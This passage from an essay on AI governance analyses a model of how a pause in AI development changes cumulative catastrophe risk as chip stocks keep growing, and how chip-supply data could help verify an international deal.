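Suppose that safety research during the pause achieves nothing. The lab still accumulates chips, so after the pause it passes through each later level of capability faster and spends less time running each dangerous model. The change in cumulative risk is

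ΔH = δ × h(F*) − ∫ h(F) × t₀′(F) × C ÷ (e^(γt₀(F)) + C) dF

where C = e^(γz) × (e^(γδ) − 1) and the integral runs from F* to 1.

F is capability, which rises from 0 at the start of the surge to 1 at the end, and F* is the level at which the lab pauses. The pause begins in month z and lasts δ months. h is the monthly danger of running a model, t₀(F) is the month in which a lab that never paused would reach level F, and t₀′(F) is the time that lab would spend per unit of capability there. Research capacity grows at rate γ, doubling every year if compute doubles every six months. The first term is the danger of waiting, and the integral is the danger the lab avoids by moving faster afterwards. If the cumulative risk is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

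For a 12-month pause at the start of the surge, waiting adds 0.028 to H and faster progress subtracts 0.201, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%. If the lab pauses later, the reduction from faster progress barely changes, but waiting becomes more dangerous because the lab keeps running a stronger model. The two effects are equal for a pause that starts at month 12.8, and starting later than that raises the risk.

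The same equation implies that a year's pause at the start delays the end of the surge by only 5.2 months, because the lab resumes with twice its usual research capacity. The resulting jump lowers the risk in this model, although it is what opponents of a pause fear.

Slower chip growth makes the pause less useful. If compute grows 2.5× a year and the 18-month surge and 75% risk stay the same, the equation puts the crossover at about month 11.3 instead of 12.8. A pause at the start then lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 3.6 percentage points instead of 4.7. If compute did not grow at all, a pause without useful safety research would only add risk. In the two-country model, by contrast, zero growth would be ideal, because the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months.

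The benefit of speed depends on the assumption that training a stronger model is equally dangerous however quickly the lab does it. If the danger rose more than proportionally with speed, as it might if researchers had no time to test each model, catching up quickly could make the pause harmful. Gan acknowledges this limit.

How well safety research works matters far more than the chip effect. If it works as well as Gan's baseline assumes, a 12-month pause at the start that moves research computing power into safety lowers the probability from 75% to 15%. The 15% figure also assumes the lab resumes at its original pace and does not use its new chips to catch up.

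Both of Gan's models treat chip growth as fixed. Weaker demand for chips during a long pause would shift the results toward slower growth. Plan A might avoid much of this effect because it allows larger training runs for several years before the halt.

### What chip supply would show

Plan A's inspectors would collect better data on the world's chips than anyone has now. If the governments published the totals, outsiders could estimate how fast research would surge if the deal collapsed. Under the fivefold rule, each doubling of the chip stock would make the surge about 1.6 times as fast.

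Sales totals would not show whether or when the deal was about to collapse. A surge would start because a government decided to cheat or withdraw, and it would run on chips already installed. The surge that Forethought describes for 2033 would last two weeks, so it could end before any related order appeared in sales figures.

The growing stock of chips would therefore indicate how large a jump could be, but not when it would happen. An observer who treated the growth as a sign of an imminent jump would raise a false alarm every year the deal held. A larger stock would also shorten the time between the first sign of a breach and a much stronger model.

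A mismatch between production and declarations would be more informative. Analysts could use wafer, memory and packaging figures to estimate how many AI chips had been made, then compare the result with the number that governments declared. A large shortfall would suggest that someone was hiding chips. The method would probably miss a small shortfall, because estimates of chip sales have wide margins of error.

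Chip supply would give the clearest warning if governments agreed to freeze it. Under Forethought's alternative, building a new fab or placing a large order for lithography machines would break the agreement, years before any new chips were made. Under Plan A, new fabs would be expected, so an observer could not tell from their construction whether the deal was at risk.
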